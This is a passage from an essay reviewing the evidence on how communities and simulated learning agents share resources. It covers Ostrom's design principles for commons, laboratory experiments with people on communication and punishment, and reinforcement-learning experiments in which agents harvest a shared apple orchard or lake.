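The fairness requirements are that rules fit local conditions and contributions, and that users have a say in them. Monitoring and graduated sanctions are about enforcement, and settling disputes serves both fairness and enforcement.

A federation of nine irrigation groups in the Philippines divided water roughly in proportion to what each group contributed. The three groups that supplied 48% of the labour and materials got 55% of the water, and the three that supplied 22% got 20%. Many such groups also give each member one plot near the head of the canal and another near the tail. In a dry year they can leave the tail plots unwatered, so everyone loses about the same amount.

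The principles also suggest that second-order free-riding can be avoided when monitoring is easy or benefits the monitor. A Valencian farmer waiting for his turn to take water can watch his neighbour with no extra effort. In several Japanese villages that shared mountain land, patrols known as detectives could demand cash and sake from trespassers and keep both. Ostrom adds that monitors are the first to learn how many others are obeying a rule, which is useful to them because people are willing to obey as long as most others do.

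The Japanese villages punished offenders in steps. Intruders lost their harvest, and the village held their tools and horses until they paid a fine. In extreme cases, a village could ostracise or banish someone. Villages also considered the circumstances. One detective caught 30 people, including heads of leading households, cutting poles before the official date. Their vegetables would have died if they had waited, and the village asked them for a donation to the school. During the depression of the 1930s, witnesses in another village kept quiet about widespread illegal cutting because they thought it was temporary and knew the offenders were desperate.

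The communities Ostrom studied tolerated some cheating, and how much depended on who cheated and why. She found none where a single breach ended restraint for good, which is the threat that supports cooperation in the folk theorem.

### Later tests of the principles

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 later studies and coded 77 individual cases from them. They split three of the principles in two, then checked whether each was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. Counting the successes among cases with and without each principle gives this:

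| Principle | Mainly concerns | Successes with it | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear who may use the resource | Access | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear limits to the resource | Access | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules fit local conditions | Fairness | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits match contributions | Fairness | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | Fairness | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
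| Monitors are present | Sanctions | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | Sanctions | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Graduated sanctions | Sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Both | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Freedom to organise | Autonomy | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Nested organisations | Structure | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

For each principle, communities that followed it succeeded more often than those that did not. Success was most common with accountable monitors and proportional benefits. It was less common with graduated sanctions, perhaps because a penalty scale has little effect if it exists only on paper. In a comparison of three Indian forest communities, all had such a scale, but only the successful one applied it strictly.

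The figures have gaps because many of the original studies didn't mention every principle. Only 22 cases had usable information on whether benefits matched contributions. Fieldworkers may also be more likely to describe a fair division when the scheme has worked. Cox and colleagues were at Indiana University, the home of Ostrom's research group, though they tried to limit bias by putting the original authors' conclusions ahead of their own impressions.

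Testing the principles one at a time can't show whether they depend on one another, so Baggio, Barnett and colleagues recoded 69 of the same cases and looked for combinations (*Explaining success and failure in the commons*, 2016). Successful communities had an average of 8.7 of the 11 principles (counting the split ones separately), and unsuccessful ones had 4.3. No single principle was enough for success. Rules that fit local conditions and benefits that matched contributions were common in the successes and rare in the failures, whether the resource was a forest, a fishery or an irrigation system. Graduated sanctions came next. Clear membership mattered more for resources that move around, such as fish, and accountable monitors mattered more for forests and canals.

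These results are encouraging for fairness norms, but only 27 of the 69 cases had complete information, and very few of those were fisheries. Baggio and colleagues also counted a community as successful only if it had no problems with conflict or trust. People who think their shares are unfair tend to quarrel, so part of the link between fair shares and success may come from the definition of success.

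### Objections to the field evidence

The most obvious problem is that Ostrom chose her main cases because they had lasted, so the features they share may also have been present in the failures. She then scored the failures, and none met more than three of the eight principles. This is somewhat reassuring, although she both devised the principles and did the scoring. The later reviews are a better check, because nearly half of the cases with information on membership were failures.

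Field studies don't show how often communities develop rules for sharing a resource. Nobody knows who first proposed the rules in Törbel or Valencia, or how many similar villages tried such rules and gave up. In *An Analysis of the Global Applicability of Ostrom's Design Principles*, Gari, Newton and colleagues (2017) list the performance of young institutions among the gaps in earlier reviews. Ostrom wrote that her long-lived cases showed the feasibility of self-government, but "obviously not the likelihood" of it. This is probably the biggest limitation of the field evidence on whether fairness norms emerge reliably.

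Ostrom's successful communities were also unusually stable. Their members shared a past, expected their grandchildren to farm the same land, and differed little in wealth or ethnicity. No resource in her book had more than about 15,000 users. Cox and colleagues think that several of the principles could work on a larger scale, but their review included no cases that could test this. They also found studies in which links to outside markets weakened cooperation, possibly because people with other sources of income depend less on the shared resource.

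Critics also point out that powerful members can capture a local institution. In Alicante, another of the Spanish irrigation systems, for example, a farmer needed 1.8 hectares to vote in the general assembly, although 63% of the farms were smaller than one hectare. Ostrom still scored Alicante as satisfying the principle that most users can help change the rules, and classed its institutions as robust. They may well have been robust, but a system can last for centuries while most of the people who depend on it have no vote. Törbel's rules protected the pasture partly by excluding newcomers. A community can therefore do well by Ostrom's standard and still fail the test that a norm should be good and fair.

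The last objection is that correlation doesn't establish cause. A study of 95 community-managed forests in India found that forests with guards were in worse condition. The researchers thought villages had hired guards because their forests were already in trouble. Rules can also look more effective than they are, if trust between neighbours both protects the forest and makes it easy to agree on rules. Some critics in Cox and colleagues' review think that trust is the main cause of success and that the principles are mainly a sign of it.

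Changes over time provide somewhat better evidence. When Nepal nationalised its forests, villagers who had protected them began to overuse them. In 1978 the government began to encourage the return of forest land to village control, with promising results for replanting. This fits the principle of freedom to organise, though other things may also have changed. Laboratory experiments, including some of Ostrom's, can change one condition at a time.

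### From villagers to software agents

Many of the principles depend on facts about people that don't automatically hold for software. Graduated sanctions require lasting identities. If an agent can come back under a new name, it will always be treated as a first-time offender and can keep overfishing for a fine of a few pennies each time. Banishment has the same weakness, and an agent that has finished its task may lose nothing by leaving, whereas a farmer expelled from Törbel would have lost a livelihood and a place in the community.

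Learning agents also have less dependable memories than villagers, who remember who cheated and whose neighbours hear about it. A simple Q-learner has no record of who did what, and a language-model agent's notes last only as long as somebody keeps them.

Perhaps the biggest difference between these communities and software agents is that agents can be copied. Suppose five owners each run one agent on the full lake, and every agent takes an equal share of the 50 tons. If one owner starts five more copies, the share falls to 5 tons per agent, and that owner's six agents take 30 tons while the other owners get 5 each, even though every agent has followed the rule. Mawelle had the same problem with nets, but new nets were expensive and took years to accumulate. The Japanese villages gave rights to households instead of individuals, and a household couldn't split in two without the village's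 permission. A similar remedy could work for software if shares went to owners, however many agents they run, but someone would have to verify who owns what.

An agent could empty a resource so quickly that no person would notice in time, and a penalty that arrives a week later would be useless. But a computer system can log every withdrawal, which makes monitoring far easier than it is for riders patrolling a canal. Simulated agents can also go through the equivalent of Alanya's decade of trial and error very quickly, provided the simulation resembles the place where they will be used.

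Villagers usually had some say in the rules, and the fishers of Alanya spent ten years working theirs out. By contrast, a designer normally fixes the rules for trained agents in advance, although some experiments with language models let the agents write their own laws. In 2012 the computer scientist Jeremy Pitt and colleagues set the rules themselves, encoding Ostrom's principles in simulations of artificial agents. Such simulations can test whether the principles work for software, but they can't show that agents would arrive at the principles by themselves, because the programmer supplies them.

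## Laboratory experiments with people

An experimenter can put people into groups at random and let only some groups talk or fine one another, whereas a fieldworker can't give guards to only half the villages in a district. If the groups with the new rule do better, by more than chance would explain, the rule is responsible. In a village, the cause might have been trust between neighbours. The experimenter also sets the payoffs, and therefore knows how much each group could have earned. However, most of the players are students or paid volunteers who don't know each other, the stakes are a few dollars, and an arrangement described as lasting may last only an hour.

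### Agreements and fines

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared groups that could make agreements, groups that could fine one another, and groups that could do both. They played the eight-player game that Falk and colleagues later analysed, in which the group earns most when it takes 36 units in total, but selfish players take 64 in total. In each round, players privately divided their tokens between the commons and a safe investment that paid 5 cents a token.

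Some groups received 10 tokens per player and others 25. Selfish players should put 8 tokens into the commons in either case, but a player with 25 tokens can gain more by cheating. If seven players invest only 4.5 tokens each, the eighth can raise their profit from 40.5 to about 76 by investing 10 tokens, or to about 102 by investing 20.

Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, reports the results of the whole series as a share of the most a group could have gained from the commons:

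| What players could do | 10 tokens each | 25 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 37% | −3% |
| Talk before every round | Nearly 100% | 62% |
| Fine one another | – | 39% |
| Talk once, then fine | – | 85% |
| Design their own scheme, and agreed on one | – | 93% |
| Design their own scheme, but didn't agree | – | 56% |

Selfish play would earn 40% of the maximum, and the groups with 10 tokens came close to that. The groups with 25 tokens did slightly worse than if they had left the commons alone, which the theory doesn't explain. Few individuals invested the predicted 8 tokens. Many followed a rule of thumb, investing more in the commons if it had just paid over 5 cents a token and less if it hadn't, so groups kept overshooting and cutting back. In 1997, Peter Deadman programmed artificial agents with similar rules of thumb and got the same swings. Researchers have since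 run the experiment with language models.

In the talking condition, players left their terminals before each round and sat facing one another. They mostly kept their agreements, even though their decisions were anonymous and nobody could enforce a promise, conditions under which game theory predicts that talking will have no effect. Players with 10 tokens broke their agreements in 19 of 368 opportunities (5%), and players with 25 tokens did so 13% of the time. Players could see the group's total but not who had cheated, so they scolded the unknown culprit (one called him a "scumbucket"), and cheats often went back to the agreed amount.

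Players in the fining condition could see what everyone had invested and could pay 5 to 20 cents to take 10 to 80 cents from another player. They did this often, especially when fining was cheap, although selfish players would never do it. The group's return rose to 39%, but the fees and fines cancelled out the gain. Some fines went to players who had invested little in the commons. Ostrom calls this "blind revenge" by people who had been fined and suspected these players. A single discussion beforehand raised the return to 85%, or 69% after fees and fines.

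Finally, six groups of experienced players could decide whether to have fines and how large to make them. The four groups that agreed on a scheme defected 4% of the time, and the two that didn't agree defected 42% of the time. This is consistent with Ostrom's principle that users should have a say in the rules. But the groups weren't assigned to agree or disagree, so the four that agreed may have been more cooperative to begin with.

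### A resource that regrows

The commons in those experiments started afresh every round. *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen, Holahan and colleagues, 2010) used a commons that could run out. Five players moved around a 29-by-29 grid in real time, collecting tokens worth 2 cents each. The grid started with 210 tokens, and new ones grew fastest when it was neither full nor nearly bare. In a four-minute period, a group that rushed to collect tokens would get little more than the original 210, while a group that kept the grid about half full and harvested the rest just before time ran out could get about 665.

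The experiment involved 165 people in 33 groups. Each group played six periods, three with no way to talk or punish and three with text chat, punishment or both. Half of the conditions began with the plain periods and half ended with them. Punishing someone cost one token and took two from the target.

Groups that began with the plain periods stripped the grid in about 90 seconds, and even faster in the second and third periods. They harvested more slowly when they could chat, and many agreed to wait a set time before harvesting anything. In a statistical analysis of all the groups, the ability to chat added about 92 tokens per period, while punishment added about 4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

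In both sets of experiments, people paid to punish even when they couldn't talk, and the group was no better off once the costs were counted. Before those costs, punishment improved the harvest in the earlier game but not on the grid. Janssen and colleagues think this is because a fine on the grid was hard to interpret. A player who lost two tokens might have been fined for harvesting too fast, taking too many, or harvesting in the wrong place. Punished players slowed down if the group had been able to chat, but otherwise behaved like everyone else.

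Players who couldn't chat also said they hesitated to punish for fear of retaliation. This fear had some basis, since 13% of punished players in those groups retaliated, compared with 9% in groups that could chat.

The benefits of chat persisted after it was switched off. However, groups that had been able to both chat and punish did worse once they lost both. The decline occurred only in groups that had punished someone. Janssen and colleagues suspect that punishing weakened the agreement, but those groups may have punished because their agreements were already failing. Either way, a group that needs frequent sanctions probably doesn't have a very secure norm.

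### Who gets punished

Most laboratory work on punishment uses a public goods game, in which people contribute to a shared fund instead of taking from a shared resource. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, Fehr and Gächter (2002) gave each member of a four-person group 20 units of money. Every unit contributed to the fund paid 0.4 units to each member, so the contributor lost 0.6 units and the group gained 0.6 overall. In some rounds, players could then pay one unit to reduce another member's earnings by three.

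Fehr and Gächter reshuffled their 240 students after each round so that nobody met the same person twice. A punisher therefore couldn't benefit from a target's later improvement, which rules out the explanation that Krasnow and colleagues give for punishment in stable groups. More than four-fifths of the students still punished someone at least once. Mostly, students who had contributed more than average punished those who had contributed less. Contributions rose over time when punishment was possible and fell when it wasn't. Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment to anger at free-riders.

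Whether punishment supports cooperation among strangers depends on whom people punish. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, keeping each group together for ten rounds. With punishment available, students in Boston contributed an average of 18 of their 20 tokens, while students in Athens contributed 5.7. In Boston, nearly all the punishment went to low contributors. Students in Athens and Muscat also punished high contributors a great deal, and in some cities this cancelled any benefit to cooperation.

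Such punishment was more common in countries with a weaker rule of law and more tolerance of things like tax evasion. The players were all students, from only 16 cities, which is too narrow a sample to support strong conclusions about national character. But the payoffs and instructions were the same everywhere, so they can't explain the difference. The attitudes or experience players brought to the game mattered, and a sanctioning system that works well in one population can fail in another.

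### Fines with an explanation

If fines fail because people don't know what they are for, explaining them should help. *Punish and Voice* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2013) tested this at a Spanish university, with twelve groups of four in each of three conditions. The groups played a public goods game for 30 rounds. During the middle ten, participants could punish in one condition, send a message in another, and do both in the third. The message named an amount that "one should contribute" and gave one of three reasons: everyone would be better off, it was the right thing to do, or there would be consequences for the recipient.

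| Average contribution out of 20 | First ten rounds | Rounds 16–20 | Last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages only | 8.3 | 9.9 | 5.1 |
| Punishment only | 6.3 | 10.7 | 3.8 |
| Both | 8.2 | 14.5 | 9.1 |

Messages alone worked almost immediately, but their effect faded once people saw others ignoring them without penalty. Groups that could both send messages and punish contributed the most, and they assigned an average of 0.16 punishment points, compared with 1.24 in groups that could only punish. Only the groups with both options earned more in the middle rounds than at the start, by about 12%.

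The punishment-only groups happened to start with lower contributions, so the final contributions exaggerate the difference between them and the groups that could both punish and send messages. Contributions rose by 4.4 tokens in the punishment-only groups and by 6.2 in the groups with both options. Adding messages helped more by reducing how much the groups spent on punishment.

Andrighetto and colleagues found that contributions fell in all three conditions once people could no longer send messages or punish, but groups that had been able to do both still contributed more than those that could only send messages. In Janssen's grid experiment, by contrast, the benefits of chat lasted better in groups that hadn't also been able to punish. The difference may come from how often people punished. A message with a specific number leaves little to argue about, and groups that rarely need to punish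 have fewer lingering grudges.

People also adopt the local way of punishing. Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, asked 314 adults in Quebec how they would react to breaches of everyday norms, such as a parent swearing at a daycare. At first they chose to do nothing 73% of the time. They then saw how 22 other people would react to different breaches, most of whom favoured gossip, avoidance or confrontation, depending on the condition. When they considered the original breaches again, they moved towards the reaction they had seen most often. These were hypothetical choices by a sample that was 93% women, so they are weak evidence of what people would give up to enforce a norm. But they suggest that a habit of enforcement can spread without Axelrod's metanorm, under which people punish those who fail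 to enforce.

### When punishment makes a group better off

Individual experiments vary one or two things at a time and fix the rest, which makes conflicting results hard to reconcile. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size (2 to 20), number of rounds (1 to 30), chat, and the cost and size of punishments. They ran 360 conditions with 7,100 people recruited online. The conditions came in pairs that differed only in whether punishment was allowed.

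Welfare was measured on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything. In the first wave of experiments, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what people had, but lowered welfare from 0.71 to 0.63. In a second wave, which repeated each of 40 new conditions about ten times, welfare was 0.72 without punishment and 0.68 with it, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

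The effects of punishment varied widely around the averages. In the second wave, punishment lowered welfare from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst setting and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best. The poor average may be partly due to how cooperative people already were. When a group contributes 73% without any threat of punishment, punishment can't add much, but it can still lower welfare a lot.

Alsobay and colleagues then trained a statistical model on the first wave and used it to predict the second. It explained about half of the variation in how well groups did with punishment. Average forecasts from 53 academics and 500 laypeople were barely better than guessing the overall mean every time, and no individual forecaster was more accurate than the model. Only six of the academics had published on public goods games, though, and the test covered just 20 pairs of conditions.

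Chat was the most useful predictor. Scrambling the data on whether a group could chat increased the model's error by 60%, compared with 18% for the next most useful feature, whether people's money started in their own account or in the shared fund. Longer games made punishment more beneficial only if the group could chat. Even then, the benefit was smaller when players could see one another's earnings, perhaps because they noticed that free-riders were doing well or worked out whom to retaliate against.

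Starting the money in the shared fund, the second most useful feature, matters here because it makes the game more like a common-pool resource, where people decide how much to take. Punishment worked better in this version when players could withdraw any amount, and worse when they had to take everything or nothing. The lake and most real fisheries are closer to the first case.

The cost and severity of punishment hardly improved the predictions. This is surprising because, in the theory, the cost of imposing a fine determines whether anyone will impose it. Designers of agent simulations also have to set this cost. Alsobay and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have missed the effect. The evidence for communication is much stronger, since it is consistent with the earlier experiments and comes from a far greater variety of games.

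### How much people dislike inequality

The theory of inequity aversion makes specific predictions about these games if we know people's α (dislike of being behind) and β (dislike of being ahead). *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles, giving more weight to the precise ones. It estimated the average α at 0.47, with a 95% probability that it lies between 0.30 and 0.64, and the average β at 0.33, with a range of 0.27 to 0.40.

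Fehr and Schmidt's original figures imply averages of 0.85 for α and about 0.32 for β, so people seem to mind being behind less than the two researchers first supposed. Estimates of α range widely, from −0.46 to 4.5, and about 40% are zero or negative, meaning no dislike of being behind. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that α is at least as large as β in everyone, but α was larger in only 57 of the 140 cases with estimates of both. The two parameters were essentially uncorrelated.

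Some of this variation comes from the method. The average α was 0.63 in games where people respond to one another and 0.12 in tasks where one person chooses between ways of dividing money. The average β was 0.11 in the interactive games and 0.31 in the individual tasks. Nunnari and Pozzi suggest that α in the interactive games also captures a wish to repay good or bad treatment. If so, it doesn't measure only a dislike of unequal outcomes, and a value measured in one kind of task may not apply to another.

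Fehr and Charness (2025), in *Social Preferences*, conclude from a broader review that a large majority of people care about more than their own payoff. But these preferences are too weak to protect the lake by themselves, because restraint there requires every fisher to have a β of at least 0.6. By Fehr and Schmidt's figures, 40% of people reach that level, so only about one in a hundred randomly drawn groups of five would consist entirely of such people.

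Yet groups in the 1992 game came close to the best possible return by talking alone. Inequity aversion would support that outcome in a single round only if all eight players had a β of at least 0.875. Repeated rounds may have helped, but talking probably did more than let fair-minded players coordinate. People also seem to feel bound by a promise and to dislike being scolded for breaking one.

Inequity aversion doesn't fully explain the punishment either. In a group of four, a lone enforcer with the average α should pay at most 0.11 units to remove one unit from a free-rider. Even with two others helping, the limit for people with average values is about 0.17. Fehr and Gächter's students regularly paid 0.33. Anger at being exploited, which isn't in the formula, is a better explanation. Giving agents human values of α and β therefore copies only some of what makes people cooperate.

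### A learned rule for dividing the resource

In the experiments so far, people had to restrain one another. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Can Promote Sustainable Human Behaviour in a Common-Pool Resource Problem*, Koster and colleagues (2025) instead used a trained planner to divide a shared pool among four people in each round. The people could keep what they received or return some of it, and whatever they returned grew and refilled the pool.

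Equal shares tended to deplete the pool, while shares proportional to what players had returned could leave some players with nothing to give back. Oin and colleagues later found the same weaknesses in their simulations.

Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate human players, then used reinforcement learning to train a planner on those imitations, with the players' total earnings as its reward. The planner learned to temporarily give less to people who had returned little, and to give more when the pool was full. With real people, the planner produced a larger and more equally shared surplus than the simple rules did. The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that behaved similarly and could be explained to players, who preferred it.

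The planner's approach resembles the graduated sanctions in the successful communities Ostrom studied. It also avoids second-order free-riding, since no player has to pay to withhold someone else's share. But the players neither chose the rule nor enforced it, and their restraint depended on a planner that controlled the whole pool, which nobody does on an open lake where each fisher decides how much to take.

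## Simulated agents that learn only from their own reward

Unlike people in laboratory experiments, the agents that Perolat and colleagues trained in 2017 did not start out knowing how to promise, blame or share. They only received a reward for each apple they picked. The experiment is now mainly a historical baseline, and researchers who have since rebuilt its simulated orchard have often got different results.

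### The orchard

Twelve agents move around a grid of apples for 1,000 steps, after which the game starts afresh. At each step, an empty apple site may regrow, depending on how many apples remain within two squares:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

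A thinned patch recovers slowly, and a stripped patch stays bare until the next game. The set-up resembles the token grid that Janssen and colleagues used with human participants, but agents tag one another with the 25-step beam instead of imposing fines. Tagging doesn't directly change any agent's reward, though the tagger loses a little time chasing and aiming.

Each agent learns separately with a deep Q-network, a neural-network version of Q-learning. It sees 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side. All other agents appear in the same red, so it can't tell them apart, and its network keeps no record of earlier steps. The discount factor γ is 0.99 per step, so an apple 100 steps away is worth about 37% as much as an apple now, whereas at 0.9 it would be worth almost nothing.

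A single agent, alone on a small map, learned to harvest apples efficiently without exhausting them. The learning method could therefore manage the resource, but problems arose when agents had to share it.

### Plenty, depletion and recovery

Apples stayed plentiful for roughly the first 900 games. The agents began by moving at random and picking whatever apples they came across, which gave the group a harvest close to the highest it would ever reach. They gradually learned to head for dense patches. They soon stopped tagging because it brought them no benefit at this stage.

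The agents then became so good at picking that, from about game 900, they stripped the orchard too fast for anything to grow back. The apples were gone by the middle of a game, and at the worst point the agents collected less than half as many as they had when moving at random.

Harvests began to recover at about game 1,500. With few apples left, an agent could gain by tagging a rival and taking the apple the rival was about to pick. Agents first learned to do this when apples were scarce, and later also did it when apples were more plentiful. The group's harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level, and the apples lasted the whole game.

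Tagging helped because it reduced the number of agents picking apples. If twelve agents each spend 75 steps in play and then 25 out, an average of nine are in play at once, and they can pick as greedily as before. Perolat and colleagues also trained agents that couldn't tag, and these often stripped the orchard before the end of the game. If the agents had recovered mainly by learning restraint, removing tagging should have mattered much less.

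Tagging didn't enforce a rule about how much to take, though it looks like a sanction. An agent that can't recognise its rivals or remember what they did can't single out the greedy ones. It would gain just as much by tagging a restrained neighbour who was close to an apple.

### Exclusion and territory

An agent that can keep others out of an area suffers the whole loss if it overharvests there, so it has a reason to hold back. To test this, Perolat and colleagues let only one of the twelve agents tag. That agent took over a small part of the map, drove the others out and generally kept its apples healthy. The other eleven usually depleted the rest of the map, and they earned less. Territories have also appeared in human fisheries.

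*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test environments for groups of learning agents, includes an orchard with rooms that one agent can defend. The paper describes this defence as converting a hard group problem into several easier single-agent ones. Defending rooms solves overuse, but it does so by making the resource less of a commons.

It also reduces fairness. Perolat and colleagues gave all twelve agents the beam again and put them on four maps, three of which had walled regions. Inequality was greater where a region had a single entrance, because one agent could guard that entrance. The first agent to learn to do this took most of the apples for a long time. On one of these maps the others eventually caught up, but on another, where one region was more productive than the rest, they never did. With several entrances or no walls, learning first gave no lasting advantage.

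### Reading a Schelling diagram

Perolat and colleagues used a Schelling diagram to work out what the agents had an incentive to do. They ran games with different mixtures of trained agents that tagged and trained agents that didn't. The diagram plots the average reward of each type against the number of non-taggers. If one type's line is always higher, that choice is better whatever the other agents do.

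After 3,000 games of training, taggers earned more than non-taggers in every mixture, so the only equilibrium was for all twelve agents to tag. But the group earned the most in total with seven non-taggers and five taggers. That mixture was unequal because the taggers earned more, and unstable because any non-tagger would gain by starting to tag.

Agents in the orchard gain reward by tagging, so the group ends up with too much of it, the reverse of second-order free-riding, which leaves a group with too little punishment. Designers could run into the same problem if they try to ensure that some agent imposes sanctions by rewarding it for doing so or by reducing the reward it loses.

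The orchard therefore lasted without a fairness norm. No agent expected another to take a certain share, and agents didn't use the beam to enforce a limit. Where agents could hold territory, the apples survived best in places most of the group couldn't reach.

Perolat and colleagues argue that agents unable to bargain, build consensus or appeal to an official still sometimes kept a commons going, as some animals do. In the published paper, they conclude that trial and error alone "may sometimes be sufficient" to manage a shared resource. They don't claim that their agents were fair, but the conclusion seems right as a claim about keeping the resource alive. It is also a useful warning against assuming that every healthy commons depends on a norm. How often trial and error is enough depends a great deal on the set-up.

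### Attempts to repeat the recovery

In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) trained agents in the same kind of orchard with two learning methods. Agents using deep Q-networks reproduced the collapse and the recovery. Agents using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), now a more common method, collapsed and did not recover, even with longer training and different settings.

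PPO learns from games played with the agent's current behaviour, while a deep Q-network can also reuse older experience. Caftory and colleagues suggest that once all the PPO agents are stripping the orchard, they have little chance to learn anything else from their new experience. The team didn't test this explanation directly. But if the choice of algorithm alone determines whether a group recovers, the 2017 result is weak evidence about selfish learners in general.

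PPO agents could escape the collapse when their reward for apples was replaced with a learned reward based on how well the whole group had done. But in one version, equality steadily fell when the group's total harvest was the only goal.

Walls didn't help selfish PPO agents either. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained groups of seven agents on three maps: an open one, one with two single-entrance rooms, and one with rooms that each had two entrances and so needed two guards. They compared agents rewarded for their own apples with agents that all received the group's reward.

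| Map | Return, own reward | Return, shared reward | Apples left, own reward | Apples left, shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 67 | 420 | 0.9 | 23.7 |
| One entrance per room | 71 | 338 | 1.7 | 17.6 |
| Two entrances per room | 69 | 342 | 1.4 | 17.8 |

Slower regrowth may explain part of the difference from 2017. With the same number of neighbouring apples, apples in SocialJax regrow two to ten times more slowly, which leaves less margin for error. Still, agents that had rooms and a beam to defend them with hardly did better than agents on open ground.

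Fighting doesn't always help the survivors. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) measured rewards in a two-agent version of the orchard. Each agent earned about 0.3 per step when both left each other alone and sometimes waited for regrowth, but only about 0.06 when both tagged each other and stripped the apples.

Equality is a poor sign of success here too. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), the baseline agents' harvest peaked, then fell and settled well below that peak, and hardly any apples were left at the end of a game. Their equality scores were still high, as were those of every other method in the comparison.

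The lake is an even simpler test, because agents cannot remove rivals. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained ordinary Q-learners on it in groups of 5, 10, 100 and 200, enlarging the lake to match. Every group emptied it in the first month, at all three rates of random exploration. Agents asked for an average of 41 to 48 tons each from a lake that could sustain 10 each, yet equality was about 0.9.

At their γ of 0.9, the threat of a grab once the stock drops would be enough to support restraint if the agents never chose at random. But agents have to explore in order to learn. Suppose there are five fishers and one choice in ten is random. Even if one fisher takes only 10 tons, the other four push the total catch above 50 tons in about 22% of months, and each accident sets off the grab. This risk lowers the value of restraint from 100 tons to about 45, so asking for 50 tons right away becomes the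 better choice.

### Patience and group size

Selfish learners can do better when the damage is reversible. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derive the conditions under which cooperation is stable for Q-learners whose actions improve or degrade their environment. In their group game, *k* agents choose whether to contribute. Contributions grow by a factor *r*_A in a healthy environment and *r*_B in a degraded one, and the group shares the proceeds equally. Each defector makes degradation more likely, and recovery requires everyone to cooperate. If γ(*r*_A − *r*_B) is at least 1, cooperating in both environments is stable when

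*k* < *r*_A + γ(*r*_A − *r*_B)

Suppose contributions quadruple in the healthy environment and don't grow in the degraded one, so *r*_A is 4 and *r*_B is 1. At a γ of 0.5 the limit is 5.5, so groups of five can sustain cooperation. At 0.9 the limit is 6.7, which allows groups of six. Since γ is always below 1, the limit stays below 7, so groups of seven or more can't sustain cooperation however much the agents value future rewards.

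The stability of cooperation doesn't guarantee that agents will reach it, because universal defection is stable too. In simulations of the two-player version, though, agents that started as defectors consistently learned to cooperate, helped by chance variation in their experience. Geng and colleagues also found that cooperating only while the environment is healthy was fragile when agents explored, which fits what happens to the threat on the lake. Cooperating in the degraded environment as well, and so restoring it, was more robust. This is the best evidence that self-interest alone can produce restraint, but it depends on an environment that always recovers once everyone cooperates, unlike a stripped apple patch or a collapsed lake.

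Group size also matters in the orchard. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, started with one PPO agent and added others during training, up to seven. A single agent collected more apples than any group did. Groups of two to four sustained the apple supply in all five runs, while groups of five to seven depleted it. Each agent in a larger group bears a smaller share of the damage it does, as economic theory predicts. But the orchard stayed the same size, so larger groups also had less room for mistakes, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

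Willis and colleagues drew a Schelling diagram in which an agent earned more by overharvesting however many others held back, which is an ordinary social dilemma. Guo and colleagues drew one for a similar orchard in which an agent did better by holding back if all the others did, but worse if some didn't, which is a coordination problem. The diagrams can differ because each compares particular trained behaviours, and a different greedy agent can produce a different diagram. In Guo and colleagues' open orchard, one greedy agent was enough to severely reduce what the other six earned. When the orchard was divided into two rooms, it took more than one, because an agent that had stripped one room still had to find its way into the other.

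Willis and colleagues also measured how far selfish agents were from cooperating. They made each of the seven agents that had learned to strip the orchard give away part of its reward, split equally among the other six. All five runs recovered when agents kept only 29% of what they earned. When they kept 33%, the average harvest was just over half as large, and results varied widely between runs. Agents that had previously trained only on their own learned restraint while keeping slightly more than 29%, but they took longer, and they didn't learn it when they kept everything.

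## Simulated agents that dislike unequal outcomes

Selfish learners often stripped the orchard, and when the apples lasted, it was largely because some agents kept others away from them. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) added inequity aversion to the agents' rewards, using the form Fehr and Schmidt had proposed for people, and trained groups of five in two games.

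The agents' dislike of unequal outcomes helped in both games, but a different half of that preference helped in each. Later studies have also found conditions in which the preference leaves a group worse off than selfishness does.

### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

Fehr and Schmidt's function compares final payoffs. In a game of 1,000 steps, agents eat apples at different moments, so comparing their rewards step by step is misleading. Suppose one agent eats an apple on each of the first 20 steps, while its neighbour holds back until step 21 and then eats one. A comparison of step 21 alone would put the neighbour ahead.

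Hughes and colleagues therefore give each agent *j* a running total *e*ⱼ that slowly fades. At each step *t*, the old total shrinks a little and any new reward *r*ⱼ is added:

*e*ⱼ(*t*) = γλ *e*ⱼ(*t* − 1) + *r*ⱼ(*t*)

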